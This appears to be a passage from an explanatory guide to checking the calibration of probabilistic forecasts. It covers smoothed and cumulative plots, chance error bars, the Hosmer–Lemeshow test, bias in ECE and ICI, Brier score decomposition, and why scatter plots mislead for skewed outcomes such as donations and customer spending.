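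Splines are the main alternative. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* describes the method as an extension of the logistic regression behind the calibration slope. In place of a straight line, the analyst fits

log-odds of the event = s(log-odds of the prediction),

where s is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that join at a few chosen points. With a straight line for s, the result is the calibration slope again. With a flexible s, the curve can follow the diagonal at low risks and bend away from it at high ones, as the heart attack model's does.

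These curves use every case and cover the full range of predictions, which is why Riley and colleagues prefer them. But the analyst must choose how much to smooth. A narrow loess window follows noise as well as real changes, while a wide one can flatten a real error. Wüthrich finds it often difficult to tell whether a wiggle comes from miscalibration or noise, and treats local regression as indicative rather than definitive. The integrated calibration index (ICI), the average gap between the smoothed curve and the diagonal, also depends on the smoother, just as ECE depends on the groups.

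Smoothed curves also need care at the ends. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, note that the usual smoothers are roughly unbiased if the true curve is smooth, except near the limits of the predicted risks. A case at the very top of the range has neighbors on only one side. Software will still draw a line that looks reliable there, even through a handful of cases, so a smoothed curve needs a histogram under the plot as much as grouped points do.

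### Plots of cumulative differences

It is also possible to check calibration with neither groups nor smoothing. Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, sorts the cases by prediction, subtracts each prediction from its outcome, and keeps a running total. With outcomes y and predictions p, the height of the plot after k of the n cases is

C(k) = [(y₁ − p₁) + (y₂ − p₂) + … + (yₖ − pₖ)] / n.

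The horizontal axis shows k/n, the share of cases counted so far. Over any stretch of the plot, the slope equals the observed frequency minus the average prediction. The line rises where the predictions are too low, falls where they are too high, and stays level where they match the outcomes.

For the clinic's 1,000 appointments, the line rises from 0 to 0.010 over the lowest fifth, which had 10 more missed appointments than predicted. The next fifth had 6 more, which takes the line to 0.016. The line is at the same height at the end of the third fifth, drops to 0.006 over the fourth, and falls by 0.022 over the last to finish at −0.016. Dividing that last fall by 0.2, the group's share of the appointments, gives 0.11, the same gap of 11 percentage points as in the grouped table. The line's final height is the overall observed frequency minus the average prediction.

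For the bank's loans, the line would rise to 0.0024, return to zero, rise again to 0.004 and return to zero. The plot keeps the cases in order, so both errors that cancelled within a group would be visible. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (Sadatsafavi and Petkau, 2023) measures miscalibration by the line's greatest distance from zero, which requires no grouping or tuning. For the bank's loans, that distance would be 0.004.

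These plots take practice to read. To learn how often a 30% forecast came true, a reader has to find the right part of the axis, estimate the slope there and add it to 30%. The height of the line there can mislead, because it includes the errors from all the lower predictions. Chance alone can also make a running total drift up or down. Tygert therefore draws a triangle at the start of the line to show how far chance would typically move it, and warns readers not to treat every small drift as miscalibration.

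### When ten plain groups are enough

Grouped plots work well for many purposes. In Tygert's simulations with 1,000 and 10,000 cases, they generally showed the simpler patterns of miscalibration about as well as cumulative plots did. They worked less well with 100 cases. In one example of that size, the cumulative plot still showed roughly the right error at both ends of the scale, and it showed that there were too few cases to judge the middle. Tygert concludes that choosing between the methods may be a matter of convenience and personal preference.

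Ten groups are also usually enough to rank models or groups of patients from better to worse calibrated. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests clinical risk models on different groups of patients, computes ECE for 1,248 sets of predictions, using both ten equal-width groups and ten equal-size groups. The two rankings nearly agree, with a correlation of 0.96, but the individual values are less dependable. They differ by 0.010 on average and by as much as 0.069, which is as big as the average ECE with equal-width groups.

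Ten groups suit a general check on a thousand or more cases if the predictions are well spread. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends aiming for roughly equal numbers of cases in each group and no empty groups, but notes that this is impossible if a model never uses part of the scale. Redrawing the plot with five groups and again with twenty quickly tests whether the pattern depends on the grouping.

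Ten groups are not enough when a decision depends on a narrow range of predictions. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, they need to know whether about 10% of patients with predictions near that threshold have the outcome. A group that runs from 4% to 17% can lie exactly on the diagonal even if the predictions near 10% are badly wrong. A smoothed or isotonic curve is a better choice in this case, if there are enough patients near the threshold to estimate it well.

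## How much of a departure from the diagonal is chance?

Even a calibrated forecaster's points often miss the diagonal by chance. If the chance of rain is 30% on each of ten days, the most likely number of wet days is three, but exactly three occur only 27% of the time. To judge whether a gap reflects bad forecasts, a reader needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

Take a group of n cases that all have the prediction p, and suppose the forecaster is calibrated. Each outcome has variance p(1 − p). If the outcomes are independent, their variances add up, and the number of events has variance np(1 − p). The observed frequency is that number divided by n, and dividing by n divides the variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error of the frequency:

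SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

A calibrated forecaster's point lands within one standard error of the diagonal about two times in three, and within two standard errors about 95% of the time. For a forecast of 30%, the standard error is 14 percentage points with 10 cases, 4.6 with 100 and 1.4 with 1,000. The Niamey groups averaged fewer than ten forecasts each, so chance could easily move a group's point by 15 percentage points.

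The clinic's five groups had 200 appointments each:

| Group | Mean prediction | Observed frequency | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.025 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.025 | 4.4 |

Chance could easily explain the gaps in the three middle groups, but not those in the first and last. Groups 1 and 4 both miss the diagonal by 5 percentage points, but the gap in group 1 is much stronger evidence of miscalibration because frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less by chance than frequencies near one half.

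The table relies on two approximations. The first treats every prediction in a group as equal to the group's average, which slightly overstates the variance. If the predictions in the top group run evenly from 0.70 to 1.00, the gap there is 4.5 standard errors instead of 4.4. The second, using the normal curve to convert standard errors into probabilities, matters more because it works badly when a group has few expected events. The bottom group had 20 missed appointments where the model predicted 10. The normal curve puts the chance of 20 or more at about 1 in 1,700, but an exact binomial calculation gives 1 in 375.

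### Consistency bars and confidence bands

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed drawing the range of luck on the plot itself. Their method simulates a calibrated forecaster who makes the same kinds of predictions as the real one:

1. Draw a new set of predictions at random from the forecaster's own, allowing repeats.
2. Give each one an invented outcome, which is 1 with probability equal to the prediction.
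3. Group the cases as before and work out the observed frequencies.
4. Repeat this many times, and draw a bar over the middle 90% of the frequencies in each group.

These are consistency bars. They lie around the diagonal because the simulated forecaster is calibrated by construction, and joining them gives a consistency band. For the clinic, the bottom group's bar runs from roughly 0.025 to 0.075, and its observed frequency of 0.10 is well outside that range. The top group's observed frequency of 0.74 is also well outside its bar, which runs from roughly 0.81 to 0.89. The other three groups fall inside their bars. The method works with any grouping and doesn't depend on the normal curve.

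Bröcker and Smith also suggest plotting the same information on "probability paper", where the vertical axis shows the share of simulated frequencies that fall below the observed one. A calibrated forecaster's points are about equally likely to land at any height. The clinic's bottom group would be at about 0.997 and its top group almost at zero. This makes the strength of the evidence easy to see, which is hard on the ordinary plot.

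Confidence bands lie around the estimated curve instead of the diagonal, and they show which true frequencies are compatible with the data. Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate them by generating outcomes from the recalibrated probabilities (the isotonic curve) rather than from the original predictions. For the clinic's top group, the usual formula gives a 90% confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.79. A manager deciding how many appointments to double-book needs this interval because it shows how large the error might be, whereas the consistency bar only helps judge whether there is an error.

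Confidence intervals and consistency bars usually mark the same points as suspicious, but they can differ in small groups. Suppose 20 patients have a predicted risk of 10% and none of them has the event. The simple confidence interval calculates its standard error from the observed frequency, 0, so its width is zero, as if the true risk were known to be zero. The consistency bar correctly includes this result, since 12% of such groups would have no events even if the predicted risk were right.

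More data narrow the bands, at a rate that depends on the forecasts. If the forecaster uses only a few values, such as multiples of 10%, halving the width takes four times as many cases. If every case has its own prediction, it takes about eight times as many with Dimitriadis and colleagues' isotonic curve, because the curve's groups become narrower as the data grow.

Most error bars apply to one point at a time. With ten groups and 90% bars, a calibrated forecaster has about a 65% chance of at least one point falling outside its bar, so a single such point is weak evidence of miscalibration. Having every point inside its bar doesn't show that the forecasts are calibrated either. With only 20 cases in each group, the bars are so wide that a poorly calibrated forecaster could also pass.

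### When forecasts are not independent

The variances add up only if the outcomes are independent. If a snowstorm keeps 20 of the clinic's patients at home on the same day, that is closer to one piece of bad luck than to 20. If r is the average correlation between pairs of outcomes in a group, the variance of the observed frequency becomes

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r].

Even a small r matters in a large group. With r = 0.02 and 200 appointments, the term in brackets is about 5, so the standard error is 2.2 times as large and the 200 appointments give about as much information as 40 independent ones. The clinic's largest gap would be 2.0 standard errors instead of 4.4, and the gap in the bottom group would be 1.5 instead of 3.2.

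Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, tested the usual bars, which assume that outcomes are independent. They simulated 1,000 series of 400 successive forecasts, all calibrated by construction, in which neighboring outcomes were correlated. Bars that should have contained 90% of the points contained 54% to 67% when the correlation died away steadily, and 45% to 60% when it was stronger and came back in cycles. An analyst using these bars would often have judged calibrated forecasts to be miscalibrated. Pinson and colleagues' remedy is to simulate series with the same pattern of correlation over time as the real one. With sensible settings, the resulting bars contained about 87% to 91% of the points.

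They then checked 42-hour forecasts of wind power in western Denmark. Each forecast gave levels of output and, for each, the probability that output would stay below it, so every level defined a yes-or-no event. Judging by eye, they would have called the forecasts unreliable in two of the three periods, but with the wider bars they could reject calibration in only one of those two. The period with the most forecasts (800, against 600 in each of the others) had the widest bars because its outcomes were the most strongly correlated.

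Pinson and colleagues accept that independence may be a tolerable assumption for ordinary yes-or-no forecasts, since the days with a 30% forecast are often scattered across the year. It is a poor assumption for a set of questions about the same election, where one surprise can determine the answers to a dozen questions. Dimitriadis and colleagues also assume independence for their bands, or at least that the order of the cases doesn't matter, and warn that this may not hold in practice.

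### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Squaring the gaps in the last column of the clinic's table and adding them up gives a single test of the whole plot. This is the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic:

HL = Σ (O − E)² / [n p(1 − p)],

where the sum runs over the groups, O and E are the observed and expected numbers of events in a group, n is its size and p its average prediction. For the clinic it is

10.5 + 1.4 + 0 + 2.0 + 19.0 = 32.9.

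If each gap is measured in standard errors, its square averages 1 when the predictions are calibrated, so the total for five groups averages 5. On new data, the total for calibrated predictions follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, one for each group. It exceeds 11.1 only 5% of the time and would reach 32.9 about four times in a million.

If the clinic had fitted its model to these same appointments, there would be fewer degrees of freedom. Fitting a logistic regression with a constant term makes the expected total equal the observed total, so the gaps can no longer vary freely. The fit also removes most of any overall tilt. Analysts therefore set the degrees of freedom to the number of groups minus two. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) states that this rule rests on simulation,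 not classical theory. Using this rule on new data makes calibrated predictions fail the test too often.

The result depends on the grouping. If the clinic put all 1,000 appointments in one group, the statistic would be 1.1 on one degree of freedom, which is no evidence of miscalibration. In the bank's loans, the lowest equal-width group would add zero to the statistic because its errors cancelled. The order of tied cases can also decide the result. Ebrahim, Khattab and El-Kotory (2026), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links*, tested a model on data about beetles in which many records had identical predictions, so a group boundary could split a tie. Sorting the tied records at random gave p-values from 0.006 to 0.78, while listing the events first gave a p-value below one in ten million. They also found that, in data on 8,873 patients, the test missed a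 clear misfit when a widely used rule set the number of groups, but detected it with groups of 25.

Whether a model passes also depends on the sample size. Suppose the clinic had only 250 appointments, with the same predictions and the same observed frequencies. Every squared gap would be a quarter as large and the statistic would be 8.2, which calibrated predictions exceed 14% of the time. The model would pass, although it is as wrong as before. In a very large sample, almost every model would fail. If the predictions in all five groups were off by just one percentage point, the error would add about 0.9 to the statistic with 1,000 appointments and about 91 with 100,000. Few clinics would care about an error that small. Because the p-value depends on both the size of the error and the amount of data, a pass or a fail is of little use without the plot.

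Statisticians have proposed several ways to adapt the test to large samples. One is to test whether the misfit exceeds a tolerable size instead of whether it is exactly zero. Another is to run the test on a smaller sample of standard size drawn from the data. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) replaces the groups with isotonic regression and frames the test as a bet against calibration, in which a large profit is evidence of miscalibration. In simulations, this version reliably detected a curved error with more than 2,000 cases, but with fewer cases it had less power than the original test.

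The test is also weak because it responds to every possible pattern of gaps and uses a degree of freedom for each, as *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression that tolerates a few* (2026) explains. Real miscalibration is usually smooth, like the clinic's tilt, so a test aimed at smooth patterns needs less data to detect it. Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared more than twenty tests in simulations and found five that were consistently more powerful than Hosmer–Lemeshow, including the GiViTI test, which fits a flexible curve to the log-odds.

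The more powerful tests can also be more sensitive to data errors, though. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, one grossly wrong value per thousand records raised the false-alarm rates of GiViTI and two similar tests from about 5% to between 25% and 39%. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test stayed near 5%, because a corrupted record is just one case among many in its group. No test replaces looking at the curve. In a study of low birth weight, Ebrahim and El-Kotory fitted a model that left out important interactions between risk factors, and it passed nearly every test.

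### Expected calibration error and the integrated calibration index

A test gives the strength of the evidence, but people comparing models usually want the size of the error. The expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average gap, measures this:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |observed frequency − mean prediction|,

where n_g is the size of group g and n is the total number of cases. The clinic's groups are equal in size, so its ECE is (0.05 + 0.03 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.11) / 5 = 0.048. On average, the predictions are about 5 percentage points away from what happened.

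The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average vertical distance between a smoothed calibration curve and the diagonal. The average is taken over all the cases, so the parts of the scale with the most predictions count most. E50 and E90 are the median and the 90th percentile of the same distances.

Both measures ignore the direction of the error. This stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling, but it also means that chance errors can't cancel. A calibrated forecaster's points fall above the diagonal as often as below it, and both kinds of miss count as positive. If a gap is normally distributed around zero with standard error SE, its average absolute size is

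SE × √(2/π), or about 0.80 × SE.

For the clinic's five groups, the average standard error is 0.0267, so a calibrated forecaster with the same predictions would have an ECE of about 0.021 on average, which is the noise floor. The clinic's ECE of 0.048 is more than twice that. With only 250 appointments, the floor would double to about 0.043, and an ECE of 0.048 would be barely distinguishable from perfect calibration. Using more groups also raises the floor, because each group has fewer cases. With ten groups of 100, it would be about 0.030.

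A published expected calibration error (ECE) means little without the sample size. For example, on the 287 questions in Wang and colleagues' test, a calibrated forecaster whose predictions were spread evenly over ten equal groups would have an average ECE of about 0.059 by chance alone. If GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were spread this way, its ECE of 0.058 is no evidence of miscalibration, but chance would rarely produce an ECE as high as Claude Opus 5.5's 0.110.

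### Folding, and how to correct for it

In November 2026, Sadatsafavi and colleagues explained how this bias varies along a curve. Suppose the true error at one point is 0.010, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.040 or −0.020. The estimate is right on average, but taking its absolute value changes −0.020 to 0.020, which raises the average to 0.030.

In their example, which uses a bell-shaped distribution, a true error of 0.010 gives an average measurement of 0.025, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.03. When the true error on the same curve is 0.045, the average measurement is 0.047, because few of the estimates fall below zero. The bias is largest where the predictions are calibrated and almost disappears where they are badly wrong, so subtracting the whole noise floor from a measured ECE corrects too much. For the clinic, this subtraction would leave 0.027, although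 most of the measured error comes from groups where folding adds very little.

One of the two kinds of correction tested is the plug-in method. It treats the estimated error at each point as the true error, calculates how much folding would add to it, and subtracts that amount. This usually corrects too little when the predictions are nearly calibrated. Folding adds most when the true error is zero, but the estimate is almost never exactly zero, so the method calculates too small a bias.

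The inversion method works backwards from the measured value to the true error that would produce it on average. If the measured value is below the noise floor, the method returns zero. An analyst can apply it to each point separately or shrink the whole curve by one common factor, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues call global inversion. For the clinic's five groups, global inversion shrinks every gap by about 15% and lowers the ECE from 0.048 to about 0.041.

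In simulations where the model was exactly right and the true ICI was therefore zero, the uncorrected ICI averaged 0.0245 with a loess curve. Global inversion reduced this to 0.0083. For miscalibrated models, it cut the average bias from 0.0087 to 0.0024. However, the typical error of a single estimate hardly changed (0.0127 before correction, 0.0124 after), and with one of the other smoothers it rose slightly. The correction reduces systematic overestimation, but it does not make a single estimate from a small sample much more accurate.

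They also used data on heart attack patients to show how large the exaggeration can be. They fitted one model to 8,830 patients and another to only 500, then checked both on random samples of different sizes, repeating the whole procedure 100 times. The average results were:

| Model | Patients in the check | Uncorrected ICI | After global inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 8,830 patients | 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0067 |
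| Fitted to 8,830 patients | 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0039 |
| Fitted to 500 patients | 500 | 0.0194 | 0.0144 |
| Fitted to 500 patients | 32,000 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |

The first two rows show the same model, but its uncorrected ICI is three times as high with 500 patients as with 32,000. The noise floor at 500 patients was 0.0120, so nearly all of the ICI of 0.0130 could be due to chance. The model in the last row has roughly four times the true error of the model in the first, but the uncorrected ICIs in those rows make the two look about equally well calibrated.

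This matters most when comparing groups of people. Many fairness checks compare a model's calibration across ethnic groups, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues mention one in which the smallest group had less than a tenth as many people as the largest. With a tenth of the cases, the noise floor is about three times as high. For predictions like the clinic's, it would be 0.021 for 1,000 people and 0.067 for 100. The model would seem worse calibrated for the smaller group even if it were perfectly calibrated for both. It may really be worse for them, since small groups also contribute few cases to the data used for fitting, but we can't tell from the uncorrected numbers. A simple check is to compute the ECE on random samples of 100 people from the larger group.

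The usual confidence intervals don't solve the problem. Analysts often compute them by bootstrapping, recalculating the index on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. Every value is positive, so the interval can never include zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Global inversion can return exactly zero, so its intervals could include zero, but nobody has yet tested how well they perform.

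### Splitting a score into three parts

ECE also doesn't measure whether predictions are informative, however much data there is. A forecaster who gives the base rate every day has an ECE of about zero. Forecasters therefore use scores that depend on both calibration and discrimination. The best known is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, for which lower is better.

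The score splits into three parts. Let S be the score of the actual forecasts, S_C the score they would have had after recalibration (replacing each prediction with the observed frequency for its group), and S_R the score from giving the base rate every time. Then

- miscalibration = S − S_C,
- discrimination = S_R − S_C,
- uncertainty = S_R,

and S = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events.

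If we replace each prediction with its group's average, the clinic's model has S = 0.1816, S_C = 0.1780 and S_R = 0.2315. Miscalibration is therefore 0.0036 and discrimination 0.0535. The model does much better than predicting the base rate, and correcting its tilt would improve the score by only 2%. The ECE of 0.048 doesn't show this, because it isn't on the same scale as discrimination. Miscalibration squares the gaps, so a few large errors count for more than many small ones, and the top group alone accounts for two-thirds of the total.

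Chance inflates this measure too, but the correction is simpler. On average, a squared estimate equals the squared true error plus the squared standard error. A calibrated forecaster has no true error, so with the clinic's groups it would average 0.0008, the mean of the squared standard errors. The clinic's average is 0.0036, nearly five times as large.

As Zhu and Ebert point out, statistical correction can in principle always fix miscalibration, but it cannot add discrimination. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, give an example in which half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and the other half a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. One who could tell the two kinds of case apart would score 0.09. Recalibration can't recover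 any of the 0.16 difference, because the first forecaster gives every case the same forecast.

The classic version of the split, by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, is exact only if all the predictions in a group are identical. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this restriction by using the isotonic curve for the recalibrated forecasts. Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can then be negative. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, state the same identity without bins. Here are Dimitriadis and colleagues' results for four sets of rain forecasts at Niamey:

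| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather simulations | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Historical rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistically adjusted simulations | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The weather simulations have the worst score, below even forecasting the base rate every day (0.244). But they discriminate better than two of the three alternatives, and without their miscalibration they would score 0.200, better than any forecast in the table as issued. The 0.200 is somewhat optimistic, because the isotonic curve was fitted to the same days it corrects. The statistically adjusted version removed most of the miscalibration but lost some discrimination, and scored 0.232.

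## Why are scatter plots hard to read when outcomes are skewed?

A scatter plot can make calibrated predictions of amounts look badly wrong if most outcomes are small and a few are huge. The plot has one point per case, with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the actual outcome on the vertical. It is the obvious chart for amounts because they don't seem to need grouping. A yes-or-no outcome can only be 0 or 1, so its observed frequency has to come from a group of cases, but an amount can land anywhere, including exactly on the diagonal. Plotting each case separately is reasonable if the outcomes are spread evenly around their predictions.

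Customer spending is usually skewed. Zhu (2026), in *CC-OR-Net*, a study using data on more than 300 million users, describes "whales", customers whose spending matters greatly, though low and medium spenders vastly outnumber them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mini-Game Lifetime Value Prediction in WeChat*, report that often only about 0.1% of people who register for a game ever buy anything in it.

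### The KDD Cup donations

The 1998 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, supplied a public dataset with the same problem. The Paralyzed Veterans of America, a US charity, had sent a fundraising letter to 3.5 million past donors in June 1997. Competitors had to predict how much each of 191,779 "lapsed" donors, whose last gift was 13 to 24 months old, gave in response. The organizers released the outcomes for about half of these people and kept the rest as hold-out data. KDD Cup's *Documentation to Accompany KDD-CUP-98* (1998) gives these figures:

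| | Data for fitting | Hold-out data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95,412 | 96,367 |
| Gave nothing | 90,569 (94.9%) | 91,494 (94.9%) |
| Gave something | 4,843 | 4,873 |
| Mean gift, counting zeros | $0.79 | $0.79 |
| Mean gift among givers | $15.62 | $15.61 |
| Smallest gift | $1.00 | $0.32 |
| Largest gift | $200 | $500 |

On a scatter plot of the hold-out data, the vertical axis has to reach $500 to include the largest gift. Each letter cost $0.68, so the charity needed to know who would give more than that on average, but on a plot 20 centimeters tall, $0.68 is about a quarter of a millimeter above the bottom. Nineteen out of twenty points lie at zero, mostly on top of each other. If both axes have the same scale, predictions of a dollar or two are squeezed into the bottom left corner. Stretching the horizontal axis would separate them, but the diagonal would then be almost flat along the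 bottom of the plot.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the mean, $0.79, for everyone in the fitting data. The 90,569 people who gave nothing are below the diagonal by $0.79 each, and the 4,843 givers are above it by an average of $14.83. Each set of errors totals about $71,800, so they cancel, as calibration for the mean requires. But a reader sees about 19 points below the diagonal for every point above it, and would probably conclude that the prediction was much too high.

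### The zero-inflated lognormal model

A simple model of such outcomes shows how misleading the plot can be. Wang, Liu and Miao (2019), in *A Deep Probabilistic Model for Customer Lifetime Value Prediction*, use the zero-inflated lognormal distribution for what new customers will spend after their first purchase. A customer spends something with probability p and nothing with probability 1 − p. If the customer does spend, the logarithm of the amount follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The median of the positive amounts is exp(μ), but their mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), which is higher because of the few very large amounts. Including the zeros, the mean is

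m = p × exp(μ + σ²/2),

and this is the prediction that a calibrated model should give.

The neural network that Wang, Liu and Miao built estimates p, μ and σ for each customer. Training penalizes errors in predicting whether the customer will return and, for those who do, the logarithm of the amount they spend. Squared error in dollars would let a few top spenders dominate the training. But using logarithms makes the prediction in dollars depend heavily on σ. If the true σ is 1.5 and the model estimates 1.3, its predictions will be 24% too low even if p and μ are right.

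Separating p from the amount also helps when a higher p tends to go with a smaller amount. The veterans' charity found that the people most likely to respond often gave the least. Someone with a 10% chance of giving $8 and someone with a 2% chance of giving $40 should both have a predicted donation of $0.80.

Now suppose that 40% of customers spend anything (p = 0.4), that σ = 1.5, and that the model knows both numbers and each customer's μ exactly. A positive outcome falls below the diagonal if its logarithm is less than the logarithm of the prediction:

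ln m = μ + σ²/2 + ln p.

Subtracting μ and dividing by σ gives the distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations:

σ/2 + (ln p)/σ = 0.75 − 0.61 = 0.14.

About 55.5% of a normal distribution lies below that point. All of the zeros are below the diagonal too, so the share of points below it is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.555 = 0.82.

So 82% of the points lie below the diagonal, although the predictions are perfectly calibrated. Because μ drops out of the calculation, the share is the same for customers with low and high predictions, and the model appears to overpredict across the whole plot.

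Suppose the median amount among customers who spend is $100. Their mean is $308, and the correct prediction for every customer is 0.4 × $308 = $123. Of 1,000 such customers, about 600 spend nothing, 222 spend something but less than $123, and 178 spend more. The biggest spender typically spends around $8,000. If the vertical axis extends to $8,000, about 93% of the points are in the bottom 5% of the plot.

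To make the points look balanced, we would have to lower each prediction to the customer's median, which is zero for every customer. Even if every customer spent something and σ were still 1.5, 77% of the points would lie below the diagonal, so the zeros aren't the only cause of the imbalance.

### Do log axes help?

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so $10 is as far from $100 as $100 is from $1,000. This spreads out the crowded corner, but zero has no logarithm, so the zeros disappear from the plot. In the example, this removes 600 of the 1,000 customers. The other 400 spend an average of $308, 2.5 times the prediction.

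The plot doesn't show that average either. On a log scale, readers look at the middle of the cloud, which is the median of $100, about a third of the mean of the positive outcomes. Dropping the zeros makes the predictions look too low, and reading the median instead of the mean makes them look too high. Here these errors largely cancel, so the middle of the cloud is only 19% below the prediction.

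They would not cancel with another value of p. If the median amount is still $100 but only 10% of customers spend anything, the correct prediction is $31. If 90% spend something, it is $277. Both groups' visible points center on $100, so the model seems to predict too little for the first group and too much for the second. If customers differ only in their chance of spending, the cloud is flat and the predictions look uninformative.

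For the KDD Cup donations, a calibrated prediction of $0.79 for everyone looks far too high on ordinary axes but far too low on log axes. Log axes can't show donations of zero, and the smallest gift in the fitting data was $1, so every visible point is above the diagonal.

*Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) found zeros in the data of 48 out of 133 articles that used logarithms or related methods. A common way to keep the zeros is to add 1 to every outcome before taking the logarithm, but this makes the plot depend on the unit of money. With base-ten logarithms and amounts in dollars, a gift of $1 is 0.3 units from zero and 1.7 units from a gift of $100. In cents, both distances are about 2. The same zeros therefore sit close to the small gifts on the dollar plot and far from them on the cent plot. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) proves that estimates of a treatment's average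 effect depend on units in the same way when the outcome is log-transformed like this, and that no better transformation can remove the dependence.

Log axes do work if the outcomes are averaged first. In *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, a guide for actuaries, Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020) suggest sorting insurance data by prediction, dividing them into 100 groups and plotting each group's average outcome against its average prediction. They often use log axes, because a few very large values would otherwise distort the picture. Each average already includes the zeros, and the log axis changes only the average's position on the plot. Taking logarithms before averaging would give a different quantity. For the customers in the example who spend something, the average logarithm converts back to the median of $100, not the mean of $308.

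### Do transparency and shading help?

Even without skew, a large scatter plot has too many points to distinguish. Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019), in *On Binscatter*, note that a typical administrative dataset with millions of records produces a "solid black cloud". *Handling overlapping points*, a chapter on data visualization, discusses two common remedies: making the points partly transparent and jittering them, which means moving each one a small random distance. Another remedy is to divide the plot into small cells and shade each one by the number of points it contains.

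These methods show where the points are, but 82% of the points are still below the diagonal, so even a reader who could see the density perfectly would draw the same wrong conclusion about the spending model. Transparency can also hide the cases that matter most. According to *Modeling the Influence of Visual Density on Cluster Perception in Scatterplots* (2020), low opacity helps people judge density in large datasets but makes outliers harder to find. If each point in the KDD Cup plot were 1% opaque, the line of zeros could still be solid black, while the $500 gift would be almost invisible.

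Plotting a random sample reduces the crowding without fading the points. But a sample of 1,000 people from the hold-out data would include only about 51 givers and would have about a 1% chance of including the person who gave $500. Cattaneo and colleagues warn that a sample small enough to read may be too small to support reliable conclusions.

### Averaging answers the question

To check calibration on a scatter plot, a reader has to estimate the average outcome at each prediction by eye. This is nearly impossible when most outcomes are zero and a few large ones account for much of the total, because the reader might have to weigh ten high points against hundreds near the bottom. In the spending example, the top 1% of customers account for about a third of all spending.

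It is easier to calculate the average and plot that. The 1,000 customers with a prediction of $123 become a single point, which would lie on the diagonal apart from chance. For the charity, the average gift among people with predictions near $0.68 would show whether writing to them covered the cost. The scale problem largely disappears too. In a group of 9,600 people, one gift of $500 raises the average by only five cents, so the axis no longer needs to reach $500. (Averages can still be noisy if a few outcomes are large enough.)

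Averaging also makes a model's errors easier to see. Goldburd and colleagues point out that when skewed prediction errors are densely plotted, patterns can be hard to find even if the model has serious faults. Niemerg (2019), in *All About Them Curves*, describes a plot of every insurance claim against its prediction as "a line bouncing all over the place" and explains grouping as a form of smoothing.

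### Why not group by the actual value?

It may seem natural to group customers by what they really spent and ask what the model predicted for them. This makes calibrated predictions look biased. Take 200 customers who each spend either $100 or nothing. Half have a 50% chance of spending and a prediction of $50, and the others have a 10% chance and a prediction of $10. The expected numbers are:

| | Customers with prediction $50 | Customers with prediction $10 | Average prediction |
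|---|---|---|---|
| Spent $100 | 50 | 10 | $43 |
| Spent nothing | 50 | 90 | $24 |
| Average spending | $50 | $10 | |

The bottom row shows that the predictions are calibrated, but the right-hand column seems to show that the model underpredicts big spenders by $57 and overpredicts the others by $24. Nobody could have known in advance which customers with a 50% chance would spend, so picking out the ones who did means selecting cases in which the outcome was higher than expected.

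The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. If the predictions are calibrated, each outcome is Y = m + e, where the error e averages zero at every value of m. The errors are therefore uncorrelated with the predictions, and the covariance of m and Y is just the variance of m. A regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the variable on the horizontal axis. Therefore

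- the slope of the outcomes against the predictions is Var(m) / Var(m) = 1,
- the slope of the predictions against the outcomes is Var(m) / Var(Y) = R²,

where R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. For the 200 customers, Var(m) is 400 and Var(Y) is 2,100, so R² is 0.19. The average prediction rises by $19, from $24 to $43, when the outcome rises by $100. With more than two possible outcomes, the average prediction may follow a curve instead of a straight line, and R² is then the slope of the best-fitting line.

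Only a forecaster who explained all the variation would have a slope of 1 when grouping by outcome. The rain example showed this for probabilities, since the calibrated forecaster's average forecast was only 50% on wet days. When amounts include zeros, part of the result is certain. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, points out that a supermarket's forecast must be too high for every product that sold nothing that day, because the expected sales were above zero.

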